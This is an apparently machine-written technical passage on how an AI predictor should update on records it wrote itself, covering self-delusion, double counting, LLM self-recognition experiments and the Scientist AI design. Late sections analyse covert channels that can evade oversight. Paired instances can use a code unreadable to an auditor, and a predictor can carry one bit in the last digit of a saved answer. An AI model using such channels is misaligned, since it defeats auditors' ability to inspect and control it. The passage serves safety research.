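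The value of a note about an earlier reading depends on who reads it. Suppose the predictor saves the line "archive result for pump 7, 1 March: faulty". While the result is still in its context, the note gives it no information. In a new session with an empty context, the same note carries 0.193 nats, with the reader's own knowledge replacing H in the formula. The label lets a reader see where the result came from, so it assigns a probability of 0.8 to a fault, which is correct, and stays there if it queries the archive again. A reader that finds only "faulty" in the log and mistakes it for an inspector's entry moves to 0.9, then to 0.973 after consulting the archive.

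*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) extends the result on the value of free information to an agent that retrieves parts of its own history. Retrieving more of that history never lowers the expected value of the agent's best action. The proof uses the same probability distribution for the history and for the value of acting on it, so it does not cover an agent that is mistaken about who wrote the history.

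Cached calculations show a limit of the formal test. Suppose H includes a year of pressure readings, and a long calculation on them yields the result "leak", which the predictor caches. An ideal reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows, so it learns nothing from the cached result. A limited reasoner doesn't know the result until the program has finished, and saves hours by reading it from the cache. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* therefore defines a value of computational information in addition to the ordinary value of information. The formal test can handle cached results if it uses the limited reasoner's own probabilities, under which the result is uncertain until the calculation has run. A correct program's output then passes the test, because a different true result would have produced a different output, but a guess stored in the same cache fails.

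### Leading questions and changed answers

The answer to a leading question is partly gathered evidence and partly manufactured. Suppose an inspector is right 90 per cent of the time when asked neutrally about a pump's condition. Asked "It was faulty, wasn't it?", the inspector agrees 98 per cent of the time if the pump was faulty and 60 per cent of the time if it was sound. The answer to the leading question carries 0.128 nats of information about the pump's condition, about a third of the 0.368 from the neutral question. A "yes" should raise the probability of a fault from 0.5 to only 0.62. A reader who sees the answer "faulty" without the question, and assumes the question was neutral, would raise it to 0.9. Averaged over both answers, that reader's probability would be 0.73, and the rise from 0.5 is due to the wording of the question.

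Choosing whom to ask can have an even stronger effect. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid, where an agent could become a banker for a reward of 10 or a doctor for a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.1. Under its learning rule, the first parent's answer settled which career was right. In one setting, the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor". The trained agent went to the mother before collecting the banker's reward, for a total of 9.5. Skipping the mother and going straight to the banker's job would have earned 9.9 under the same banker's reward. The agent took extra steps to get an answer it could already predict, because the rule counted only answers it had received. This is a toy reward-learning problem and not a test of forecasting, but it shows an agent learning to obtain an uninformative record because its objective depends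 on having one.

All three definitions assume that the call does not change the answer, so that P(Y | H, do(c)) = P(Y | H). This always holds in the pump log, where the question is about a past date. It would fail if the question were whether the pump will be running tomorrow and the predictor could send a shutdown command. The confirmation that the pump had stopped would be accurate, but the predictor would have caused the outcome it was predicting. A repair order could both reveal evidence and change the answer, since the mechanic's report may reveal an old fault while the repair changes the pump's future condition. Such calls need a separate check on whether they change Y.

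The wording of a question can decide whether an agent is able to change the right answer or only to manufacture evidence about it. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can change the answer by writing the message itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing about the right answer from that message.

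### Why write access is the wrong dividing line

An operator might try to prevent manufactured evidence by allowing only read-only tools, because permissions are easy to check. The table shows four calls that the predictor could make after the archive returns "faulty". The load-test entry is based on assumed alarm rates of 70 per cent for pumps that were faulty in March and 20 per cent for those that were sound, with alarms independent of the archive's errors.

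| Call | Writes to a store? | Information about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Read an inspector's entry for the first time | No | 0.248 nats |
| Repeat the archive query | No | 0 |
| Run the pump under load and save the result | Yes | 0.084 nats |
| Add the line "faulty" to the log | Yes | 0 |

Even a read-only call can manufacture evidence, because a reader who counted the repeated query as a second independent reading would raise their probability from 0.8 to 0.94. A ban on writing would allow this call but block the load test and prevent the predictor from saving a labelled note. The ban would protect the inspectors' entries from being overwritten, but permissions may not describe what a tool does. The searches on BrowseComp were nominally reads, and websites turned them into public pages.

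To apply the test, an operator has to know how each record came about. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys methods for recording this in AI agents. It represents a run as a graph linking documents, tool calls, memories and conclusions, and it distinguishes links of influence from links of support, since a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. If content flowed from a record to a claim but nobody has established that the record supports the claim, the scheme marks only a candidate link. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from a record's origin to the final answer.

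## The correct update on a record the predictor wrote itself

Given how a record was produced, Bayes' rule determines how far it should move a predictor's belief. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a model that reads its own output. The model should treat anything that came from outside as ordinary evidence and anything it produced itself as an intervention, do(a). A model that doesn't make this distinction falls into self-delusion, because it treats its own actions as evidence about the world.

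### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, with a probability of 1/2 for each. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize. Let a be the box someone opens and o be what they find in it. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, but the records leave out θ.

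The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert has opened box 1, it infers where the prize must be:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

It therefore expects a prize, and it is always right.

When the model chooses a box itself, it imitates the expert by sampling from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. If it then updates on its choice as it did on the expert's, the same calculation will lead it to predict confidently that the prize is in whichever box it picked, even though that box will contain the frog half the time.

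The mistake lies in the factor P(a | θ), which describes someone who knew where the prize was. The model did not know, so it picked box a with some probability Q(a) that is the same for both values of θ. This probability cancels:

P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / Σ Q(a) P(θ′) = P(θ) = 1/2

The sum runs over the possible values θ′. The model should expect a prize with probability 1/2, as it did before choosing.

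When the box is open, the model also learns o. Its posterior is then one of the following, depending on how it treats its own choice:

As evidence (wrong): P(θ | a, o) = P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(a | θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

As an intervention (right): P(θ | do(a), o) = P(θ) P(o | θ, a) / Σ P(θ′) P(o | θ′, a)

The two posteriors differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which the right one omits. Both keep P(o | θ, a), so a model that treats its choices as interventions still learns from their results. Suppose the model opens box 1 and finds the frog. The right posterior puts the prize in box 2 with certainty. The wrong one is undefined (0/0), because the frog rules out box 1 and treating the choice as an expert's rules out box 2.

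Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Causal Machine Learning*. They write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, and delete the factor of the variable that someone set.

Applying the rule requires knowing what causes what, which the records alone may not show. Ortega and colleagues imagine a game in which opening a box makes the prize appear there. The expert's records would look exactly the same, but choosing box 1 would put the prize there, so certainty about its location would be justified. In the pump example, the predictor's record could not have caused the pump's condition on 1 March, because that condition was fixed before the predictor wrote anything.

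Seeing more results does not always correct the delusion. Ortega and colleagues also simulate a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, it multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, against any other given arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A pull that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3, but the deluded model applies both factors and doubles them.

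In one sample run, the predictor pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of the three runs with this error settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs that treated pulls as interventions ended on the best one. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the error can sustain itself.

### Teaching a model to condition or to intervene

A trained sequence model maps past text to a prediction and has no explicit causal diagram from which we could delete a factor. Ortega and colleagues show that it can still learn the correct update from two kinds of error signal.

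The model learns to predict observations through factual teaching, in which it predicts the next observation and incurs the log loss on what actually happens. It learns actions through counterfactual teaching. It predicts the expert's action, then samples an action of its own, which goes into the history. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what they would have done at that point. The model's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, with no penalty for the action it sampled.

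This works because the model chose every past action without seeing θ. The probability of each action, given the history before it, is therefore the same for every θ and drops out when the expected loss averages over θ. This leaves the prior multiplied by the likelihoods of the observations, as in the right posterior above. Log loss is strictly proper, so the best prediction is the distribution of the expert's next action given do(past actions) and the past observations. Gradient-based training must also block any gradient through the sampled action.

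Counterfactual teaching needs an expert on hand, and recordings cannot replace one. If a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and the model picks box 2, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A trainer could switch to a recording that starts with box 2, but in that recording the expert opened box 2 because the prize was there, so the switch restores the correlation that the training was meant to remove. More recordings do not solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave open.

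Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, propose a remedy that doesn't require an expert. In their example, a model learns from a trader whose private information makes every trade profitable. The model lacks that information but still expects a profit from any trade it makes. If its developers retrain it on its own trades, about half of which lose money, the records no longer support that expectation. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this retraining removes the delusion in the limit, and demonstrate the effect in simple games.

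But Ortega and colleagues warn that a model that learns again from a corpus containing its own text will only confirm its biases. The two claims are compatible because the trader's new records include losses, while a corpus of the model's own sentences includes no outcomes that could contradict them.

The words a language model generates are its actions, and the words a user supplies are its observations. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and generates the guess "Maxwell". At the next step, its input includes a sentence naming Maxwell. People usually write such a sentence after checking, so the model assigns Maxwell a higher probability. The damage is small when the rest of the conversation reveals the answer anyway, as Ortega and colleagues point out, but large when the rest is ambiguous.

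### Reading back a line in the pump log

In the pump log, θ is the pump's condition. Suppose that the log is empty, the predictor has not consulted the archive, and it adds the line "faulty" and reads it back. An inspector would have written "faulty" with probability 0.9 for a faulty pump and 0.1 for a sound one, so a predictor that takes the line for an inspector's computes

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

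When the predictor wrote the line itself, Q("faulty") replaces both factors, 0.9 and 0.1. Q("faulty") is the probability that the predictor would write that word given what it knew. It cancels whatever its value, so the correct posterior is 0.5. Reading the line back confirms only that the write succeeded.

The cancellation assumes that the reader still has everything the writer relied on. That assumption fails when a new session reads a note of the archive's result without having seen the archive. A predictor that ignored everything it had written would therefore discard evidence.

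### Counting one source twice

Text that an inspector really wrote can also mislead once someone copies it. Suppose the log holds an inspector's entry, "faulty", and the predictor copies it into a second file. The entry alone gives odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. A careless reader who opens both files multiplies by 9 twice and gets odds of 81 to 1, a probability of 81/82 or about 0.988. A third file with the same entry would raise the probability to 729/730, about 0.999.

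The correct update depends on how probable the second file's content is, given the first. Since the predictor copied the entry faithfully, the second file was certain to read "faulty" whether the pump was faulty or sound. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.9.

Many sources are partly dependent on each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) takes a formula for one such case from engineers who combine sensor readings and applies it to language models. If k measurements have normally distributed errors with equal variance, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the measurements carry as much information as k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 1, any number of measurements is equivalent to one, and at ρ = 0.5, ten are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. The formula is not exact for yes-or-no entries like those in the log, but the pattern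 is similar.

Counting every group of related reports once avoids exaggeration, but it loses information when each report adds something new. A reader who does not know whether two files are copies could average their log odds instead of adding them, which would give 0.9 here. Averaging would also give 0.9 for entries by two independent inspectors, when the correct probability is 0.988.

### When the author is unknown

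Suppose next that the predictor finds a single line, "faulty", and cannot tell whether an inspector or one of its own earlier sessions wrote it. Half of all entries are its own, regardless of the pump's condition, and in those it writes "faulty" or "sound" at random. The likelihoods are averages over the two possible authors:

P("faulty" | pump faulty) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

P("faulty" | pump sound) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

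With even prior odds, the posterior is 0.7 if the predictor writes its own entries at random. If it always writes "faulty", the likelihoods become 0.95 and 0.55, and the posterior falls to 0.95/1.5, or about 0.63. The posterior falls even though the line and the share of self-written entries are the same, because a predictor that always writes "faulty" wrote two thirds of the lines containing that word, compared with half for one that writes at random.

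The table adds two other habits and shows what the predictor should conclude from the line "sound". None of the figures is based on a separate reading of the archive.

| What the predictor writes in its own entries | Probability of a fault after reading "faulty" | Probability of a fault after reading "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Always "faulty" | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| "Faulty" or "sound" at random | 0.70 | 0.30 |
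| The archive's result | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Always "sound" | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A predictor that only writes "sound" can give a line reading "faulty" full weight, because an inspector must have written it. If a predictor copies the archive into the record and later queries the archive too, it must account for the possibility that the line is a copy. When the line and the archive both read "faulty", the correct posterior is 0.87, whereas treating them as independent gives 0.96.

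The correct posterior on an unlabelled record therefore depends on the predictor's own write policy, the rule it uses to decide what to write in each situation. The predictor needs an accurate model of its own past behaviour, as well as of the pumps and inspectors. If training changes that behaviour, the correct reading of later entries changes too, so the data alone may no longer determine a single best answer.

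Labels remove this dependence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* recommends recording every memory's author, source, time of writing, supporting evidence and later changes. Without this data, a later check can examine only what a memory states, not the evidence behind it. With an author field, the predictor that writes at random would assign 0.9 to an inspector's "faulty" and 0.5 to its own.

### Whether language models discount their own text

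To follow the rule, a language model has to recognise its own text and give it no extra weight as evidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how much weight a model gives its own answer. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then answered the same question again. The researchers either displayed its first answer or replaced it with "xx". In one condition they added no new information, so a Bayesian's confidence would not have changed. The model's confidence exceeded the Bayesian value by an average of 0.001 when its first answer was hidden and 0.210 when it was displayed.

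In other conditions the researchers added advice, supposedly from a second model. Across all conditions, displaying the first answer cut the rate at which Gemma changed its mind from 32.5 to 13.1 per cent. The effect disappeared when they attributed the displayed answer to another model (33.2 per cent visible, 31.3 per cent hidden). A Bayesian would do the opposite, giving weight to another model's answer, which may contain information, but not to a repetition of its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep an answer they could see. Gemma also overreacted to opposing advice, so stubbornness does not fully explain its behaviour. When its first answer was hidden, it moved 2.58 times as far as a Bayesian would.

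Models also check their own text less critically than the user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own turn. Across 14 models not specially trained to reason, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's turn. The gap was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and small or negative for reasoning models.

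Tsui planted these errors, so the figures do not estimate how often models miss their own mistakes in use. When he showed models errors they had really made, but presented them as outside text, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent. A line that a tool returns from a log also arrives as outside text. The model may therefore examine it more critically, but the line is no longer marked as its own.

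*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a sentence to a model's reasoning about a grid. The sentence said that on a second look, which had not actually taken place, the model's second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move in every case where its confidence in its first choice had been below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where it had been at least 0.95. Not all of this switching need be irrational, because a reasoner normally has some grounds to trust a note saying that it has just checked something.

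The evidence on whether models recognize their own text is mixed. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions for the next piece of text. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own output than on other text. A model before post-training showed no such difference between its own text and other models'. Post-trained models therefore distinguish their own text in some way, but they respond by continuing it more confidently, which does not show that they discount its claims.

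Models do worse when asked directly about authorship. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models fell below a 90 per cent baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and they performed close to chance when choosing its author from ten models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on pairs of words in which either the model or the experimenter had supplied the second word. The models identified their own words almost perfectly when the task made few demands on memory, but after a delay they identified the experimenter's words better than their own. A line read back from a log resembles the delayed case. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test contexts in which a model's own text alternates with tool output, and most of the models in these experiments are older than those now in use.

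A source label can help only if it is true. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim. Most models were somewhat sensitive to whether repeated messages depended on one another. They were also more likely to adopt an outside error when it matched an answer they already found plausible, and a predictor's own wrong guess in a log is likely to be an error of that kind.

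Telling a model to disregard its earlier output may not be enough. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models rely too heavily on their past responses, which spreads early errors to later turns. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a separate model that extracts the user's requirements from a conversation. When this model could see the assistant's reasoning, results were sometimes worse than with no intervention, and telling it to ignore that reasoning did not close the gap. The researchers had to remove the assistant's turns from its input. But removing them everywhere would also discard the results of some tool calls, which exist only in those turns.

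## Whether there is still one best answer

A predictor must account for its own write policy to compute the correct posterior from an unlabelled record. Once that policy is fixed, there is only one correct posterior. But if a system with tools can also choose what to write, several combinations of calls and answers can share the lowest expected loss. When an answer changes the event it predicts, there may be many answers that remain correct after release, or none.

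### Fixed records and a fixed write policy

If the predictor writes "faulty" in all its own log entries, and half of all entries are its own, then the best probability to report after seeing an unlabelled line that reads "faulty" is 0.63. Log loss is strictly proper, so every other report has a higher expected loss.

The exception is a record with probability zero. If neither the inspectors nor the predictor ever writes "uncertain", a predictor that would answer 0.1 after reading that line has the same expected loss as one that would answer 0.99.

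Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, combine several requirements to obtain a single target. Training uses a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records. Applying Bayes' rule to a prior P₀ gives the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

for a question y in a context x. This is a single number whenever x and Dₙ together have positive prior probability. The paper allows no causal model in which the system's released predictions cause the records in Dₙ. If people later observe the effects of a prediction, they can add these observations to a larger dataset for another training run, which then has its own posterior. The current target stays where it is.

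The training objective J must be zero at the posterior and positive for every other predictor. "Predictor" here means the whole function from queries to probabilities, so an error on one query is enough to make J positive. The paper does not supply an algorithm that meets this requirement. Later in the paper, J is a weighted average of the losses on individual queries, which has a single minimum only if every query has positive weight and every context has positive probability. Otherwise some answers are as unconstrained as the response to "uncertain". A designer whose predictor will read stores therefore has to train it on queries about stored records, including records of the system's own output.

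The paper also distinguishes the trained predictor's answer, Q, from the answer that the system releases, Q̃. Training must teach the predictor to answer "how probable is y, given x, if the system releases the value q?" The released value enters as an intervention, do(Q̃ = q), so it provides no evidence about the past. After the archive has returned "faulty", the probability that pump 7 was faulty on 1 March is 0.8 whichever number the system releases. For a future event, the probability may depend on q, but each hypothetical q still has one posterior.

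Finally, the predictor must be stateless. If its answers could depend on earlier queries, it could return the posterior for the first hundred queries and something else afterwards, and Q(y | x) would no longer be a single number to compare with Pₙ(y | x) in J.

Together these conditions make the target unique, but only relative to a prior. If the archive returns "faulty", a prior of 0.5 gives a posterior of 0.8, while a prior of 0.1 gives 4/13, about 0.31. Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior, for instance one that favours causal models with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on the language used. Uniqueness rules out a choice between equally good answers, but they accept that the posterior can still be wrong when the data are insufficient or the prior is bad.

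### Choosing the calls as well

Now let one instance of the predictor consult the archive and write a single bit, 0 or 1, to an empty file. A second instance, which has not seen the archive and remembers nothing of the first, reads the bit and reports the probability of a fault. Neither uses the maintenance log. Suppose the first instance writes 1 with probability s after "faulty" and with probability t after "sound". The archive returns each result half the time, so the correct posterior on reading 1 is

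P(fault | 1) = (0.8s + 0.2t) / (s + t)

If 1 stands for "faulty", then s = 1 and t = 0, and the answer is 0.8. If 1 stands for "sound", then s = 0 and t = 1, and the answer is 0.2.

| How the first instance writes | How the second instance answers | Answer on reading 1 | Answer on reading 0 | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for "faulty" | By the same code | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.500 nats |
| 1 for "sound" | By the same code | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.500 nats |
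| By tossing a coin | Ignores the bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 nats |
| 1 for "sound" | As if 1 meant "faulty" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.332 nats |

No arrangement can do better than 0.500 nats, because the archive is the only source of information. Two arrangements reach that minimum, and they require opposite answers to the same bit. There is therefore no single best answer on reading 1 until someone specifies the code. If the two instances use different codes, the result is much worse than ignoring the bit.

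Averaging the two solutions doesn't work either. The average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, and a second instance that always reports 0.5 has a loss of 0.693 nats with either writer. For a fixed writer, the expected loss has a single minimum as the answers vary, but the joint problem has two separate minima, and a training run could end at either one depending on where it starts. Training could also stall with the first instance writing at random and the second always reporting 0.5, because neither can reduce the loss by changing alone.

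Under both codes, the bit passes the test for gathered evidence, because the second instance can learn as much about the pump from it as from the archive's result. The ambiguity comes from the freedom to choose a code. A note that reads "archive result: faulty" has a fixed meaning in English, but training a pair of instances only on their final loss doesn't reward them for keeping to that meaning. They would do equally well if the first wrote "sound" whenever the archive returned "faulty", and vice versa. If the note were one letter of the alphabet instead of a bit, 26 × 25 = 650 codes would assign a different letter to each result, and all would have the same minimal loss.

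Control theorists have long studied the use of actions as messages, which they call signalling. *On Optimal Causal Coding of Partially Observed Markov Sources* (2010) describes how decision makers with different local information can communicate through their control actions. It extends the term to an encoder that sends itself a message to use at a later stage. A predictor does the same when it leaves a note for a later session that will have no memory of writing it.

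*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) shows that, in games against an opponent, a team whose members know different things is equivalent to a single player who forgets. In one of its examples, the first player privately learns a random bit and then publicly announces either that bit or its opposite, according to a code. A teammate and an opponent both guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If everyone knows the code, the team can never win. If the team tosses a coin beforehand to choose between the two codes and keeps the result secret from the opponent, the teammate is always right and the opponent is right half the time. The team then wins half its games, which is the most it can achieve because the opponent can always guess at random. An auditor who can read the bit in the pump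 file but does not know the code is in the opponent's position.

Ties also arise without any code. A predictor that has read "faulty" in the archive reports 0.8, with an expected loss of 0.500 nats. Before it answers, it may write nothing, add a line about lunch to the log, or copy the word "faulty" there. Its loss stays the same as long as it gives its own line no weight, so writing nothing and writing any useless note are tied for best. A small penalty for each call would break this tie in favour of writing nothing, but it would not decide between the two codes, because both need exactly one write.

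The choice can still matter to other readers, who may mistake the copied line for an inspector's entry, but the writer's loss does not include their error. Since the writer scores the same whether or not it leaves the line, its choice depends on the random starting point of training, a habit from earlier training, or a goal that the score does not measure.

The uniqueness result for Scientist AI does not extend to the choice of tool calls, because J compares answers with a posterior and does not rank combinations of calls and answers. The predictor can answer 0.8 when the query states that 1 stands for "faulty", and 0.5 when the query gives only the bit and 1 and 0 are equally likely to stand for "faulty". Each answer is the only correct one for its query. But whoever programs the scaffold, or a learned component that selects the calls, chooses the code, and a rule that scores calls by how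 much they reduce prediction error would score both codes equally.

### When the answer changes the outcome

The condition of pump 7 on 1 March is beyond the reach of any prediction. For events that a prediction can influence, Bengio and colleagues state a consistency condition on the released value q:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

In other words, the predictor should still assign probability q to the event after taking into account that the system has released q. A prediction that meets this condition is self-consistent. For the pump, 0.8 is the only self-consistent prediction after the archive has returned "faulty", because the right-hand side is 0.8 for every q.

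The paper's example of multiple solutions is a random walk, in which a marker on a line of whole numbers moves one place left or right at each step. Its chance of moving right equals the released prediction q, but never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every q within that range is self-consistent, because releasing it makes it correct. After 100 steps, the marker will on average be 50 places to the left of its starting point if the system releases 1/4 at every step, and 50 places to the right if it releases 3/4.

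The paper's formula seems to contain a small error. It moves the marker right when a random number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the clipped prediction, which happens with probability one minus that prediction. Only q = 1/2 would then be self-consistent, but according to the paper's next sentence, every value from 1/4 to 3/4 is. Reversing the inequality makes the formula agree with that sentence.

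At the other extreme, suppose an event has a 0.9 chance of happening if the forecast is below 0.5, and a 0.1 chance otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 is too low and any other is too high, so no forecast is self-consistent. A forecast of exactly 0.5 comes closest, with an error of 0.4.

This depends on the sudden jump at 0.5. Let f(q) be the chance of the event after a forecast of q. If f is continuous, f(q) − q is at least zero when q = 0 and at most zero when q = 1, so f(q) = q for some forecast q. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct public predictions can exist.

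A self-consistent forecast can exist and still be hard to find. If the jump is replaced with a straight line that falls from 0.9 at a forecast of 0.45 to 0.1 at a forecast of 0.55, a forecast of 0.5 becomes self-consistent. But a forecaster who starts at 0.51 and keeps revising the forecast to match the probability it would bring about moves to 0.42, then 0.9, then 0.1, and then keeps alternating between 0.9 and 0.1.

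Some weaker standards are easier to meet. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reports that even when predictions shape outcomes, there are always predictors that satisfy strict forms of calibration, and that they can be found efficiently. Calibration means, roughly, that events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. The example with the jump shows how a loose form of calibration can hold where self-consistency fails. If a forecaster alternates between 0.499 and 0.501, the event happens nine times in ten after the lower number and one time in ten after the higher. Overall, the event happens half the time, which matches forecasts of about 0.5, although each forecast was badly wrong.

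Changing the question can restore a single correct answer. Boeken and colleagues propose forecasts conditional on how people respond. Suppose the event in the example is a flood, and its chance is 0.9 if an operator leaves a gate open and 0.1 if the operator closes it. The operator closes the gate whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. No single forecast of a flood is then correct, but there is exactly one correct pair of conditional forecasts, 0.9 with the gate open and 0.1 with it closed. This works if the forecast affects the flood only through the gate, and nothing else influences both the gate and the flood. Boeken and colleagues prove that the causal diagram alone guarantees a correct conditional forecast only when the condition blocks every route from forecast to outcome. If the operator reads the pair and always closes the gate, the 0.9 forecast remains untested because nobody observes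 how often it would have flooded with the gate open.

### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor gives a separate probability for each value the system might release, instead of choosing which self-consistent value to release. In the random walk, it gives a step to the right a probability of 0.3 if the system releases 0.3, and 0.6 if the system releases 0.6. In the example with the jump, it gives the event a probability of 0.9 if the system releases 0.2, and 0.1 if it releases 0.7. There is only one right probability for each released value, so the training target needs no fixed point.

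The scaffold then compares the candidates and selects one. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the gap between q and the probability that follows from it, calibration on the fixed dataset, or a lower predicted probability of harm. If no candidate is self-consistent, the scaffold can release one that makes the gap nearly as small as possible, and it can always withhold the answer. The scaffold makes this choice instead of the predictor because choosing between 1/4 and 3/4 in the random walk amounts to choosing where the marker goes. If the predictor made that choice, the basis for it might be hidden in the learned weights, whereas people can inspect a rule in the scaffold's code.

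Another way to avoid the choice is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the person asking intends to read it, so the answer would describe a situation that won't occur. In his example, a founder asks an oracle (a system that only answers questions) how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer too. An answer of 0.1 would be correct because everyone would then give up, and 0.9 would be correct because money and effort would follow. An answer of 0.8 is also self-consistent but unstable, because a slightly different number would lead away from it. An oracle that picks one of the three makes a decision about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

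Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that leaves it no discretion. Let f(C) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the set C, with f(∅) the chance if it gives no answer. A reader who hears C may settle on any smaller set C′ inside it and act on that. The announced set should contain exactly the probabilities that such readings can bring about:

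C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

There is always a smallest set with this property. To build it, start with f(∅), add the result of every reading that the current set allows, and repeat until nothing new appears. (Some cases need infinitely many steps, and the set must then include the limits.)

The rule gives an answer for the event with the jump, where no single number would be correct. Suppose the chance is always either 0.1 or 0.9, even after the oracle stays silent or announces a set. If the chance is 0.9 after silence, the set begins with 0.9. Announcing 0.9 changes the chance to 0.1, so the set also includes 0.1, and announcing 0.1 changes the chance back to 0.9. The oracle therefore reports the set {0.1, 0.9}. This report is correct, but the reader can't tell from it which of the two to expect.

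In the random walk, if the marker is equally likely to go either way when the system stays silent, the smallest set contains only 1/2 and leaves out all the other self-consistent values. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed variant that must include every self-consistent value, and here it gives the whole range from 1/4 to 3/4. The two versions also differ in the start-up example. In his simulation, silence leads to a 0.4 chance of success and wide ranges unsettle the founder. The smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with some scattered values above that, and omits 0.8 and 0.9. The even-handed set runs from 0.10 to 0.90.

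So people still have to choose a version, and what would happen if the oracle stayed silent can determine which solutions it mentions. The advantage is that they choose in advance, without knowing whose start-up the choice will affect. Heitzig presents the method as a possible rule for the Scientist AI scaffold, but acknowledges that the scaffold releases a single output while his rule produces a set.

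### A scaffold that remembers

A stateless predictor can still be part of a system with memory, for instance if the scaffold saves every answer in a file and adds the file to the next query. Each answer can then influence later ones. Chatbots already work this way. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, but the software sends the earlier messages back with each new one. If statelessness is supposed to prevent plans that extend over many queries, such a file seems to remove that protection.

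Bengio and colleagues do not answer this objection directly, but a reply can be built from their paper. They allow a query's context to include a history of earlier queries, so they do not assume that the whole system forgets. The longer context still has a unique posterior if it has positive probability. Saved answers would have to enter the context as released predictions, which are interventions. If the file records that the system released 0.8 for pump 7 after consulting the archive, the correct answer remains 0.8 on every later query. For this to hold, the file must label each answer's source, because a reader could otherwise count the archive's result twice.

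The paper also treats statelessness only as a further mitigation against strategies that need a persistent state. The main safety argument relies on training that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, and on the claim that dangerous combinations of errors are rare among predictors with similar losses. Adding a file does not by itself change either premise. People can also read the file and the code that fills it, unlike a memory inside the weights.

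This reply succeeds in showing that the posterior is unique, but it is a weaker defence of the complete system, because a trained predictor only approximates the posterior and a file can preserve small deviations from it. Suppose the correct answer is 0.8 and the predictor gives 0.801. Its expected loss rises by only about 0.000003 nats, but if the scaffold saves the answer to three decimal places, a later call can tell 0.801 from 0.800, so the last digit can carry one bit. A predictor that gave the exact posterior could not send such a signal, but one whose training stopped slightly short of the minimum might be able to. No experiment in the paper tests whether a predictor would learn to use the digit. The argument that such coordination is rare would have to cover this case without relying on statelessness for extra protection.

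The posterior for a saved record can be unique but poorly informed. If the fixed dataset contains few examples of what this scaffold writes, the prior largely determines how the predictor interprets the file. More training on the same data would bring the predictor closer to that posterior without making the posterior better informed.

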